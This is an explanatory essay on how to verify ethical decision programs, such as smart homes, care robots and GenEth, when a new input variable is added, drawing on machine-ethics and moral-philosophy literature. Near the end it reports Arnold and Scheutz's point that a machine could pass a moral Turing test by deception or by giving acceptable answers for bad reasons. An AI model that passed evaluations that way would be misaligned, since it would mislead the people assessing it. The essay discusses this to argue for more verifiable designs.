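# Verifying ethical decision systems when new input variables are added

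## What an ethical decision system is and how a new variable enters it

An ethical decision system is a program that selects, ranks or vetoes actions using some representation of what is ethically acceptable. Researchers have built such programs for care robots, uncrewed aircraft, weapons and smart homes, and the field that studies them is called machine ethics. Each program reads input variables, which are facts about the situation such as "there is a fire" or "the patient refused". It turns them into a judgement using an ethical encoding, which is a set of rules, rankings or numerical values. Adding a variable can change decisions that nobody meant to change.

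*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a program that controls the lights in a house and can start an evacuation. If a fire breaks out at night, it should turn on the lights and start the evacuation, because people need light to find the door. The program judges its options by the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology for actions with both good and bad results. An action passes if it is not bad in itself, no intended result is bad and at least one is good, the total score is positive, and no bad result is the means to a good one. People being safe counts for 10 points. Suppose the designers also want to save electricity, so they subtract 1 point whenever the lights are on. The total is still 9, but having the lights on now counts as a bad result and is the means by which people reach safety, so the program rules out the evacuation.

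Dennis and Fisher present the finished model, so treating the cost as the last addition is only a convenient way to explain the example. But the fault did occur in their own development work, and the people who built the system could not agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards assigning the point of cost to the electricity consumed, as a further consequence of the lamps being on. The cost is then on a separate branch from the chain that runs from light to safety, and no longer blocks it.

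### Moor's four kinds of machine

Most of this literature uses the classification that the philosopher James Moor gives in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. An ethical impact agent merely has effects that matter ethically, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, as a cash machine does when it checks the balance and pays out the right sum. An explicit ethical agent handles ethical information as such. It has general principles, applies them to different situations and works out what to do when they conflict. Moor's example is the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws about protecting humans, obeying orders and preserving themselves. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, and the standard example is a normal adult human.

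Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that one machine could be of several kinds at once, and that the difference between implicit and explicit may sometimes be a matter of degree. The roboticist Alan Winfield points out in *how ethical is your ethical robot* that the steps between kinds are very unequal, with a small one from impact to implicit, a much bigger one to explicit, and then a huge gulf. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, rejects the scale outright and argues that the weaker "agents" are not agents at all. Verification doesn't depend on settling this dispute, because it requires only a program, its inputs and a stated requirement.

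Work on verifying machine ethics concentrates on explicit systems, which are programs that settle ethical questions while they run, in situations too varied for a designer to work through beforehand. These programs cannot choose their own standards of right and wrong, so Dennis and Fisher argue that the developer or deployer is responsible for making sure the reasoning is sound. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) reach a similar conclusion in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* by considering the motive to behave well. Unlike a person, who can have their own motive, a machine gets its motive from its designers, users and regulators, and each of those groups needs to be convinced that the machine does what they wanted.

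### Hand-written, learned and hybrid systems

In a top-down system, people write the encoding. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) surveys several such systems, including ETHAN, which ranks emergency plans for an uncrewed aircraft by the ethical principles each plan would violate. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) includes a case study of a more recent rule-based program, the hospital triage aid DAISY. It uses rules specified by clinicians to suggest diagnoses and investigations, and a clinician makes the final judgement. Its designers wanted a decision process that others could examine and verify.

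A bottom-up, or learned, system gets its encoding from data. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Delphi, which learned to predict moral judgements from 1.7 million annotations.

Hybrид systems combine the two approaches, and writers classify them differently. GenEth, another system in the 2018 survey, takes ethicists' verdicts on particular cases and derives an explicit principle for choosing between two actions. In a version for a care robot, the principle weighs eight features, including harm, autonomy and the robot's own readiness, and divides the possible comparisons into 13 regions. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* classifies GenEth as machine learning, but for verification the important thing is that it produces a principle someone can read. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*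 (2025) instead extends an agent trained by reward with a component that reasons about norms.

Hand-written systems are generally easier to verify because techniques developed over decades for proving properties of programs also apply to symbolic rules. Farrell and colleagues note that learned systems usually scale better. If a hybrid system learns explicit rules, the same proof techniques apply to those rules. For a purely learned system, Dennis and Fisher concede that formal proof may not be possible at present, which leaves testing.

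There is also a philosophical dispute about whether learning from data could ever be enough. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) repeats the argument that it could not, because data record what people do or approve of, and no "ought" follows from an "is". *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) reports the complaint that learned models lack transparent justification, and that some hybrid systems have the faults of both approaches they combine. But anyone who writes the rules by hand has to settle old philosophical disputes ad hoc. Charisi and colleagues add a point that I think weakens the claim that learned systems avoid this problem.

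A learning system has to use some features of its data and ignore others. A designer who records the consequences of actions but not the motives has partly chosen a moral theory. Adding a variable to the training data is therefore an ethical choice, even when nobody writes a rule.

### A separate layer, or ethics in every decision

Systems also differ in where ethical reasoning takes place. *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023) distinguishes constraint-based systems, in which one sub-system guides or restrains the rest, from global systems, which treat every decision as an ethical one.

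The usual example of a restraining layer is the ethical governor that Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech designed for autonomous weapons. It intercepts any command involving lethal force, assembles the evidence in logical form, and checks it against a list of prohibitions and obligations. It vetoes the command if even one prohibition is violated or one obligation is unmet. Keeping the governor separate makes it small enough to study alone. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) used that separation in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* to verify the choices of a governor that predicts the outcomes of a robot's options.

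A veto cannot make a robot step in to prevent harm. Asimov's first law forbids harm through inaction as well as through action, so Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, gave their ethical layer a planner that can propose its own actions. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, go further and want ethical properties to be used in choosing actions and developing the system, instead of being used to filter the results afterwards.

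The system's arrangement affects how much a new variable can influence. If only a vetoing layer reads the variable, it can change whether an action is blocked or allowed, but the options still come from outside that layer. If the layer can also propose actions, the variable can lead it to propose a new one. In a global system, the variable may affect any decision.

### Notation for the system before and after

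Dennis defines an ethical reasoner in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* as a function that takes a situation, an ethical encoding and the available actions, and returns the actions it permits. If the encoding and the actions are fixed, the function can be written as f(x), where x represents all the existing inputs. When the designers add a variable z, the system becomes f′(x, z).

f′ is a new function, and nothing guarantees that it agrees with f anywhere. If f has n true-or-false inputs, it must handle 2ⁿ situations. Adding a true-or-false input z doubles that number, because each old situation can now occur with z true or z false. The designers need to know where f′(x, z) differs from f(x) and whether they intended each difference.

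For the smart home, x records whether there is a fire and whether it is daytime, and z records whether the electricity charge applies. The table shows the double-effect conditions worked out by hand, with people's safety counted as part of the intended effect of an evacuation.

| Fire in the house | f: no charge for lit lamps | f′: charge of 1 point applies |
|---|---|---|
| By day | Evacuate, lamps on or off | Evacuate, lamps off |
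| At night | Evacuate, lamps on | No option permitted |

The designers wanted the daytime change, which keeps lamps off when they would help nobody. The night-time change comes from the same single point. A designer who tested the new version only during the day would have seen it work perfectly and missed the night-time change.

### Three kinds of addition

**A new fact** is something the system can now sense. For example, the house might gain a sensor for battery-powered emergency lighting, and the rule for when people can see might gain a matching clause. Even though no values change, the house can now evacuate people at night without the main lamps if the emergency lights are working. It therefore makes the correct decision again, which the electricity charge had prevented.

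**A new context** changes values that the encoding already contains and has no value of its own. In one version of Dennis's smart home example, people being able to see is worth 0 or 2 points, depending on the context. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021), Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues tie each such change to a guard condition, a logical formula that must be true before the change takes effect.

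**A new value or duty** adds a consideration by which the system judges actions, as the electricity charge did. In Drechsler and Plump's program, adding a duty takes only one test for whether an action violates it and one line in a table giving its priority. The program compares two actions one priority level at a time, starting from the highest, and chooses the action with fewer violations at the first level where they differ. Protection of life has priority 100, truthfulness 50 and privacy 40, so the program ranks a lie that protects someone from an attacker above the truth. An ordinary duty added below all the others can therefore only separate actions that used to tie, but the same duty added above them all can reverse any comparison not already settled by a "hard" rule, which the program applies before it compares priorities.

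One request often brings several of these at once. For example, a program cannot apply a duty to protect privacy unless it can tell whether an action discloses private information, so adding the duty also requires adding that fact.

### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether a system meets its stated requirements, and validation checks whether those requirements are the right ones. A system can pass either check and fail the other.

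In the smart home, validation failed because the encoding of the principle of double effect did not capture what people wanted the house to do in a fire. The program applied the principle as its designers had defined it, so a proof that it followed the principle would not have exposed the problem. Checking a design constraint such as "always evacuate in a fire, day or night" would have exposed it, but only if someone had thought to specify that constraint.

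Moor's imaginary "Goodman agent" fails in the opposite way, because its requirement is undisputed but its code is wrong. The program compares dates but stores only the last two digits of each year, so it treats 2001 as earlier than 1999. The error does no damage until the program receives a date after the turn of the century.

A system that passes both can still produce a bad outcome. Drechsler and Plump give the example of an assistant with a sound rule against manipulation, which it applies correctly but to a description of the situation that labels a manipulative message as harmless. Bremner and colleagues likewise accept that, in an unpredictable world, verification can show that a robot acts for the right reasons given what it believes, but not that it always does the right thing.

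Validation is harder to pin down than verification because people disagree about ethics. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes one method, the ethical Turing test, in which a machine and an ethicist face the same dilemmas and the machine passes if enough of its answers match the ethicist's. Moor preferred to ask the machine for its justifications and judge those, because human verdicts differ. A third method is to show the encoding to the people it affects and ask them to approve it. Dennis and Fisher warn against relying on this method, using the example of a smart home in which each line of the encoding looks sensible but many readers would miss the lines' combined effect. Adding a new variable z also puts earlier approvals in doubt, because the people who approved f and the ethicists whose answers it matched never saw a case in which z played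 a part.

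## Which facts an ethical decision needs, and whether each has a fixed weight

Designers usually add a variable because the existing ones leave out something that matters. But an extra variable can also do harm, so they need a reason to think it is worth adding. Lundgren (2021), in *Ethical machine decisions and the input‑selection problem*, treats both concerns as one problem by asking which inputs a machine needs to decide ethically with enough certainty, and which of them are acceptable given the harm that using them could do.

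### A perfect reasoner with a missing input

Lundgren, a philosopher, makes the very generous assumptions that we have the correct ethical theory and that a machine applies it perfectly to any description of a situation. If three factors matter, A, B and C, but the machine can read only A and B, it receives the same description of any two situations that differ only in C. It therefore treats them alike, although they are ethically different. It also treats situations that differ in A and B as different, even when they are ethically equivalent.

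Reprogramming f(A, B) cannot fix the first error, because a function has one output for each input and so cannot separate two situations that differ only in C. A program can avoid the second error in a particular case by giving two different readings the same verdict.

Lundgren uses an example from the literature on self-driving cars, in which a car must hit either a child or a grandmother. Assume, for the sake of argument, that the car should spare a grandmother before a child, but a child before any other adult. If it cannot distinguish grandmothers from other adults, it will spare the child. This decision is wrong because the adult is a grandmother, but one could still prove that the car applied its ethical theory correctly to the information it had.

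Designers might treat the missing fact as an ordinary risk. The philosopher Geoff Keeling proposed settling the values first and then maximising expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choosing the action with the highest total. Lundgren replies that this method needs a list of possibilities, which won't include a factor that nobody thought of. He adds that the acceptable amount of uncertainty is itself an ethical question. For example, how fast a car may drive depends partly on how reliably it can tell a pedestrian from a tree.

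A system with the right variable can still make a bad decision if the variable's value is wrong. Lundgren cites the crash in Arizona in which an automated test vehicle killed a pedestrian. The system classified her first as a vehicle, then as "other", then as a bicycle, and did not determine that she was in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before the accident. Investigators named the distracted human operator as the probable cause, but the system had also failed to identify her.

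### What an extra input costs

A "grandmother" variable would be hard for the car to measure accurately without invading people's privacy. A camera could estimate whether someone is old and female, but some grandmothers are young, and many old women have no grandchildren. Facial recognition linked to a family database would be more accurate, but it would make every car part of a surveillance system that tracks people who never agreed to it and get nothing from it.

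The privacy problem remains even if the machine is restricted to harmless-looking data. Lundgren points to research that used Facebook "likes" to predict users' politics, their sexuality, and whether their parents had separated before the users turned 21.

Extra inputs can also make a system harder to understand, because they add conditions to its rules or connections to its network. Lundgren distinguishes explainability (whether people can understand a decision or its justification) from traceability (whether they can follow it from input to output). Patients need explainability to give informed consent, while crash investigators need traceability. He offers the link between inputs and opacity only as a rule of thumb, and he acknowledges the argument that insisting on explanations in medicine can deprive patients of an accurate diagnosis.

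Extra inputs also take time to process, so a machine that uses them may reach its deadline with a worse estimate than a simpler machine would have had. Those inputs were unnecessary in that situation, but they might be essential in another, where there is more time or a greater need for precision. Finally, sensors and processing cost money.

Lundgren proposes that designers:

1. decide what the machine's decisions are meant to achieve;
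2. find out which technical options exist;
3. identify the ethical costs of each option;
4. judge how much certainty would justify those costs;
5. repeat the assessment for decisions under time pressure.

He expects them to go back and forth between these steps. The procedure helps compare candidate inputs, but it offers no way to notice that C was missing.

### How GenEth exposes a missing feature

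GenEth, the program that derives a principle from ethicists' verdicts, offers a way to identify the facts an ethical decision needs. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson designed it to start with no features or duties. An ethicist enters one case at a time, chooses the better of two actions, and names the features that make it better. GenEth infers a duty to maximise or minimise each feature and scores how far each action satisfies that duty. It then looks for a principle that fits every verdict so far.

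The Andersons' example is a system that reminds patients to take medication and must decide whether to notify an overseer when a patient does not agree to take it.

| Case | Ethicist's verdict | What GenEth's representation gains |
|---|---|---|
| Missing the dose will cause harm, and the patient refuses | Notify | A duty to minimise harm |
| The dose brings a small benefit, and the patient doesn't want it | Do not notify | Duties to maximise benefit and respect for autonomy |
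| The dose brings a considerable benefit, and the patient doesn't want it | Notify | A wider scale for benefit |
| The dose brings a small benefit, and the patient won't answer either way | Notify | A duty to maximise interaction |

The case of the silent patient revealed the missing feature. It had the same scores on GenEth's existing features as the case of the patient who turned down a small benefit, yet the ethicist gave the opposite verdict. This is Lundgren's situation, in which two cases match in A and B but differ in C. GenEth reports such a pair as a contradiction, and the ethicist must change a verdict, widen a scale or name a new feature. Here the ethicist named a new feature, interaction.

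For each duty, let Δ be the score for notifying minus the score for not notifying, so that a positive Δharm means notifying does more to prevent harm. GenEth's final principle prefers notifying if at least one of these conditions holds:

- Δharm ≥ 1
- Δinteraction ≥ 1
- Δbenefit ≥ 3
- Δharm ≥ −1, Δbenefit ≥ −3, Δautonomy ≥ −1 and Δinteraction ≥ −1, all together

The effect of the new variable can be worked out by hand. If the two actions do not differ in interaction, Δinteraction is 0 and the principle reduces to the previous one, so every earlier verdict stands. If Δinteraction is 1 or more, the principle selects notifying whatever the other three values are, a result that came from a single case.

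If a patient is silent and notifying the overseer would itself cause harm, Δinteraction is 2 and Δharm is −2. Not notifying was clearly preferable under the old principle, but notifying is preferable under the new one because of the interaction condition. Testing the reverse preference means swapping the two actions, which changes the sign of every Δ. Δharm is then 2, so not notifying is also preferable under the new principle. These two results contradict each other, and they arise in a case that nobody had entered.

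For this kind of reason, the Andersons call verdicts on untested cases provisional. GenEth prompts ethicists for combinations of duties that its principle does not yet cover, and lets them remove a feature or duty that turns out to be redundant. But ethicists find a conflict only when someone enters a case that contains it.

GenEth also assumes that each duty always counts in the same direction. More benefit may decide one case and be too little to matter in another, but it never counts against an action. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether morally relevant facts always count the same way.

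### Kagan's attack on adding up

The obvious way to test a new variable is to change it, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the verdict changes. Moral philosophers use the same method on people's judgements. In an example by James Rachels, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones goes in to drown his own cousin, finds him already unconscious under the water, and lets him die. Rachels expects readers to agree that Smith behaves no worse than Jones, and concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

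Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, rejects the inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out his reasoning. Rachels assumes that if a factor matters at all, it must make a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. Behind this is what Kagan calls the additive assumption, that the moral status of an act is the sum of the separate contributions of its factors. In symbols:

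S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x records whether a factor is present, and each w is that factor's fixed weight. If this formula is right, adding factor i always increases the total by wᵢ, so one pair of cases that differ only in factor i is enough to measure wᵢ.

Kagan's first objection is that other pairs of cases give the opposite result. Suppose a man will lose his arm unless a stranger dies. In one version he saves his arm by pushing the stranger under a train, and in the other by failing to pull the stranger off the track. Many people would judge the push much worse. If Rachels's pair proves that killing is no worse than letting die, then this pair proves that it is worse, and the two conclusions cannot both be true.

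He also asks why the factors should be added rather than multiplied or combined in some other way. For instance, a death might count as −10, doubled if the agent killed and multiplied by 0 if the agent acted in self-defence. Killing then scores −20 and letting die −10, but in self-defence both score 0. A tester who looked only at self-defence cases would conclude that it makes no difference whether the agent kills or lets die.

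Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, defends addition, though in a form that gives engineers little comfort. He discusses a view he attributes to Kant, that happiness makes things better when the happy person is virtuous and worse when the person is vicious. To put invented numbers on it:

| | Happy | Unhappy | Effect of happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 10 | 4 | +6 |
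| Vicious | −6 | −2 | −4 |

No single weight for "happy" fits both rows. Brown attributes this to double counting in the simple additive formula. The propositions "she is virtuous" and "she is happy" both entail "she is virtuous or happy", so adding their values counts that shared part twice. He proves that applying the formula to propositions without restriction forces every value to be zero.

His corrected formula adds only parts that do not overlap. In this example, the smallest such parts are four statements that each rule out one cell of the table, such as "she is not both vicious and happy". If the statements that rule out the cells containing 10, 4, −6 and −2 have values of −8, −2, 8 and 4 respectively, the sums reproduce the table. For instance, the last three statements are true of a person who is virtuous and happy, and −2 + 8 + 4 = 10.

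Adding up fixed values can therefore reproduce almost any pattern of judgements, but the values must then be attached to combinations of facts. The fact the designer wanted to weigh, "she is happy", still has no constant effect.

### Dancy's holism about reasons

Jonathan Dancy goes further than Kagan. He is the best-known defender of moral particularism, the view that sound moral judgement does not depend on general principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* traces the outlook back to Aristotle, who held that moral generalisations are true only for the most part. Dancy's main argument runs roughly as follows:

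1. Reasons for belief depend on context. That something looks red is normally a reason to believe it is red. For someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue.
2. Moral reasons work in the same way as other reasons.
3. So a fact that counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing, or count against it, in another. This is holism about reasons.
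4. Moral principles claim that a fact counts the same way everywhere.
5. So moral judgement cannot rest on such principles.

Dancy's moral example is a borrowed book. Borrowing a book from you normally gives me a reason to return it to you. But if I discover that you stole it from the library, then on Dancy's view I no longer have any reason to return it to you, not even one that is outweighed by a stronger reason.

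Critics can dispute step 2 by holding that some moral facts, such as the cruelty of an act, always count against it. Others deal with the exceptions by stating the reason in full. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of killing in self-defence. A defender of principles can say that the right principle was always "killing is wrong except in self-defence", rather than "killing is wrong". Similarly, the full reason to return the book is that I borrowed it from someone entitled to lend it, and that reason may hold in every case.

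Dancy answers that this confuses a reason with a condition that allows something to be a reason. Your right to lend the book allows the borrowing to count as a reason for me to return it, but is not itself part of that reason. Listing the exceptions is also a practical problem, because the list may have no end. A programmer cannot shorten it by writing "wrongful killing is wrong". *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* observes that such a principle is true by definition and uninformative. A machine that used it would need to be told whether a killing was wrongful, which is what it was supposed to determine.

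Dancy himself accepts a compromise called the default reason, a fact that counts in a certain direction unless something else in the situation cancels or reverses it. Having borrowed something is a default reason to return it, so only the exceptions need explaining. In *Problems for hard moral particularism*, Cecchini thinks strong particularism takes sensitivity to context too far. He finds the argument from holism unconvincing and prefers a theory with several general reasons.

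In code, the principle "Killing is wrong except in self-defence" makes the effect of one input depend on another, and so does a default reason with a list of defeaters. The tester therefore has the same job whether the defender of principles or the holist is right, as long as the exceptions are inputs the system can read.

### Guarini's networks

Dancy suggested that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without principles. A neural network is a program that adjusts many numerical connections until its outputs match a set of examples. Guarini (2006) tried Dancy's idea in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*. According to Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, Guarini trained a network on 22 short cases. For example, "Jack kills Jill; innocent lives are saved" was permissible, while "Jack kills Jill;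 Jack makes lots of money" was not. He then gave the network 38 more cases, and it classified them fairly well.

The network did much worse at reclassification, which means revising a verdict in light of other cases. Wallach reports that it could not produce a principle or a rationale for its answers, and that Guarini regarded this ability as essential for more developed moral machines. With 22 training cases, the experiment shows only that a network can learn some moral distinctions without anyone writing in the rules, and the network may still have formed something like a rule internally.

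Guarini later came to doubt Dancy's suggestion that network models support particularism, and used further models to question it in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*. He then trained a network on 59 cases and tested it on 267. He argued that its behaviour was best described by contributory standards, in which a feature always pushes the verdict in the same direction, but by an amount that varies with the rest of the case. This is a middle position between fixed weights and full holism.

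How he trained these later networks is also relevant to adding variables. The networks received each case one phrase at a time, and he compared two training methods. The first supplied a verdict only when the case was complete, while the second also supplied one for each partial description, so training included examples of how a further fact could change the verdict. The second method was always faster, and it trained some networks that the first could not.

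Wallach also describes a fault in the original experiment. Unless the training set contained matching cases, with Jack and Jill each doing the same permissible and impermissible things, the network could become biased towards one of them. The examples had given the agent's identity a weight that nobody intended, and a designer who looked only at the overall score on new cases could easily have missed it.

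### Testing combinations

If every variable had a fixed weight in a simple sum, testing a new one would be easy. One comparison would reveal its weight, and arithmetic would show which decisions it could change. For example, a variable worth 1 point could change only choices where the best two options were no more than 1 point apart.

Without that assumption, one comparison establishes the effect in only one situation. If a system has ten true-or-false inputs, fully testing an eleventh takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 comparisons, one for each combination of the old inputs' values. Testing the new input with each old input separately takes far fewer comparisons, but it can miss effects that depend on three facts together. For example, self-defence may excuse a killing, but not if the attacker had already surrendered. A test of "surrendered" that never includes both the killing and the plea of self-defence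 will not detect this exception.

Even a fixed number can have different effects in different situations. The smart home's electricity charge was always 1 point, but it blocked the evacuation only at night, because the principle of double effect depends on more than the total.

Designers can reduce the work if they can show that a variable can count in only one direction, as it would under Guarini's contributory standards. Suppose a new fact can count only against an action, and the program forbids any action whose score falls below a threshold. The new fact can then never make a forbidden action permissible, so designers need to recheck only the previously permitted cases. This shortcut fails for a program that picks the best of several actions, because lowering one action's score can make the program pick another. Numerical measures of joint influence can suggest which combinations to examine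 first, but designers must check all of them if a design constraint has to hold in every situation.

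## What can be proved about an ethical decision system

Checking every combination of inputs is useful only with a precise requirement to check them against. Nobody can write a formula for the requirement that the system always does the right thing. Dennis and Fisher illustrate this with the trolley problems, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in a paper on the ethics of abortion. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In other versions, saving five people requires pushing someone into the trolley's path or killing someone for their organs. Small differences in the story change people's answers a great deal, and many of the versions have no generally accepted answer, so nobody can state a rule that gives the correct output for every input.

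### Two classes of property

Dennis and Fisher therefore look for narrower properties that people can state exactly, and they identify two classes.

The first is that the program applies its ethical theory correctly. Many theories rank options, so this often means proving that the program always picks the option its theory ranks least unethical, as their group did for a robot that followed Asimov's laws. Such a proof does not show whether the theory itself is good.

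The second is that the program gives the agreed answer in chosen scenarios. A scenario can be as narrow as a single test case or as broad as "there is a fire, whatever else is true". One of their checks used a case that people can agree on even if they disagree about trolley problems: an uncrewed aircraft in an emergency could land on a public road only if no empty field was available.

Someone has to supply the agreed answers. Charisi and colleagues suggest that regulators could set the basic requirements, designers could add stricter ones, and users could enter their own preferences within those limits. They found no established method for writing down these requirements and preferences. The British robot standard BS 8611, for instance, lists issues for designers to consider but does not prescribe answers.

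*Evaluating Machine Ethics*, the slides for a later talk by Dennis, adds another group of formal properties, with fanaticism as the example. This problem affects programs that divide their confidence between several ethical theories. Suppose a program has 99% confidence in a theory that scores an action at +1 and 1% confidence in a theory that scores it at −10,000. The weighted total is 0.99 − 100 = −99.01, so the theory with 1% of the confidence determines the decision. A designer could require that this never happens. Dennis also complains that the field has few standard examples and no standard properties, which makes it hard to compare different groups' claims.

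### Four kinds of design constraint

Sorting constraints by what a checker has to compare helps designers who are adding a variable. The grouping below is not Dennis and Fisher's and is not standard in the field. As before, f(x) is the old system's decision and f′(x, z) is the new one's.

| Kind | Requirement | Example | What a counterexample consists of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | In every situation of a stated type, the system takes (or avoids) a stated action | In a fire, evacuate | One situation |
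| Priority | A lower concern never overrides a higher one | Never leave people in danger to save electricity | One situation and two options |
| Independence | f′(x, z₁) = f′(x, z₂) for every x and any two values of z | A person's age makes no difference | Two situations that differ only in z |
| Change | f′(x, z) = f(x) except in situations named in advance | The electricity charge alters decisions only by day | One situation and two versions of the system |

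Only an outcome constraint requires people to agree on the right action in a particular situation. A priority constraint requires them to agree on an order of priority. Charisi and colleagues mention a German ministry's plan for self-driving cars under which a car would always damage property rather than injure a person. Someone can accept that rule without having a view on whom a car should hit. An independence constraint requires people to agree that some fact is irrelevant.

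A change constraint requires the least agreement of all, since it only preserves what the system already did, including its mistakes. If f ignores fires in the garage, an f′ that also ignores them satisfies the constraint. Designers who rely on change constraints therefore also need some outcome constraints.

### The smart home, step by step

The smart home that would not evacuate shows that a system can apply its theory faithfully and still violate constraints that everyone would accept. Dennis and Fisher built it in Juno, their group's new implementation of HERA, an earlier ethical reasoner for robots. A model in this form has seven parts when it is used for the principle of double effect.

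| Part | Meaning | In the smart home |
|---|---|---|
| A | Actions | Turn the lights on; attempt an evacuation |
| B | Background facts | Fire; daylight |
| C | Consequences | Lights on; people can see; people leave; people are safe; danger in the house |
| F | Mechanisms, one for each consequence | Listed below |
| u | Utilities, meaning numerical values | Lights on: −1. People are safe: +10. Everything else: 0 |
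| I | The intended consequences of each action | Evacuating: people leave. Turning the lights on: lights on |
| W | The combinations to consider | Either action, both or neither |

The main mechanisms are:

- lights on := the house turns the lights on
- people can see := lights on, or daylight
- people leave := the house attempts an evacuation, and people can see
- people are safe := people leave, or there is no danger in the house

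A fire puts danger in the house. Mechanisms may not run in a circle, so the program can work out every consequence from the background facts and the chosen actions. It then permits an option only if all five of these conditions hold:

1. The action itself does not have a negative utility.
2. No intended consequence has a negative utility.
3. At least one intended consequence has a positive utility.
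4. No negative consequence is the means to a positive one.
5. The utilities of all the consequences that occur add up to more than zero.

Condition 4 needs a definition of "means". HERA uses a "but-for" test based on the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's work on causation. To test whether one consequence caused another, the program switches off the first, deletes its mechanism so that nothing can switch it back on, and recalculates everything else. If the second consequence no longer occurs, the first was a cause of it.

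In a fire at night, with the lights on and an evacuation under way, everyone gets out and the total utility is 10 − 1 = 9. If "lights on" is switched off, people cannot see because there is no daylight, so they stay in the dangerous house and are not safe. The lights are therefore a but-for cause of people's safety. Because the lights also have negative utility, condition 4 forbids the evacuation.

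The other options are no better. In the table, people's safety is part of what an evacuation is intended to achieve, but the published listing includes only "people leave". That effect has a utility of zero, so condition 3 would rule out every evacuation, even by day.

| Option at night, in a fire | Are people safe? | Total | Conditions it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | No | 0 | 3 and 5 |
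| Lights only | No | −1 | 2, 3 and 5 |
| Evacuation only | No | 0 | 5 |
| Lights and evacuation | Yes | 9 | 2 and 4 |

Dennis and Fisher blame condition 4 for the failure, but condition 2 also blocks the evacuation because their model lists "lights on" as an intended consequence of turning the lights on.

Neither condition depends on the sizes of the numbers. A penalty of a thousandth of a point would still block the evacuation, and raising the value of safety to a million would not unblock it. Only condition 5 compares the good with the bad, and the evacuation easily satisfies it.

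By day, the but-for test gives a different result. If "lights on" is set to false, people can still see by daylight, so they leave and are safe. The lights are no longer a means to anything, and the house can evacuate people without them.

This fault violates a constraint of each kind above. The house is not evacuated in a fire. The system puts saving electricity ahead of people's safety. The time of day determines whether people get out, when it should affect only the lamps. The charge changes a decision at night, although the designers wanted it to matter only by day.

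### Why approval would have missed the fault, and the proposed repair

Dennis and Fisher use the smart home example to counter the claim that a hand-written system is correct by construction, and needs no further verification, once the people it affects (its stakeholders) have approved it. They wrote the model themselves and still missed the problem because they had not fully understood the condition about means.

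Translating the model into plain English would not have helped much. A reader who added up the points would expect an evacuation, and would find the fault only by following three mechanisms in a row and applying condition 4 to the two ends of the chain. Dennis and Fisher think many people would have missed it. They ran no trial with stakeholders, so this is a guess, but their own mistake is good evidence for it.

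Having stakeholders approve the constraint would be more useful, because anyone can understand "in a fire, evacuate, day or night". A program can then check the encoding against it.

Dennis and Fisher now favour a repair that assigns the negative utility to electricity consumption instead of the lights. This repair can be checked in the same way. "Lights on" gets a utility of 0, and a new consequence, electricity consumption, gets −1, with the mechanism "electricity consumption := lights on". Switching off electricity consumption in the but-for test leaves the lights on, so people still see, leave and reach safety, and condition 4 is satisfied. The total utility is still 9, and the house evacuates.

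The repair allows the house to waste electricity by day. Evacuating with the lights on now also passes all five conditions, with a total of 9 against 10 for leaving them off. Double effect only sorts options into permitted and forbidden, so it does not rule out the option with the lower total. To prevent this waste, the designers would need another rule, such as choosing the permitted option with the highest total. In a fire, the repaired charge does not change which options the house may take.

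It is also debatable whether consumption comes after the light, since an electrician might say that the current makes the lamp shine. If the designers reversed the mechanism, so that the lights depended on consumption, then consumption would be a but-for cause of safety and the house would again refuse to evacuate. The verdict therefore depends on the direction of a single mechanism. I doubt that ethical theory can settle which direction is right, but the outcome constraint at least detects the wrong choice.

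The formal requirement can also contain mistakes. Dennis and Fisher's wording of condition 2 allows an intended consequence to have a utility of zero, but their formula requires more than zero. In the repaired model, "lights on" is intended and now has a utility of exactly zero, so the model satisfies the wording but not the formula. A checking tool would use the formula, so it would reject the model.

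### A moral Turing test instead?

One could instead judge a machine only by its answers, without using models or formulas. In a moral Turing test, an examiner discusses moral questions with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the examiner cannot tell which is which. *Against the moral Turing test* (Arnold and Scheutz, 2016) argues that this is the wrong standard because it rewards imitation. A machine could pass by deception, or by giving acceptable answers for bad reasons. It might also behave worse than it could, because imitating people includes imitating their failings.

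They propose verification instead. The designers should represent the system's norms explicitly and make its reasoning open to inspection, so that the reasoning is a reliable guide to how the system will act.

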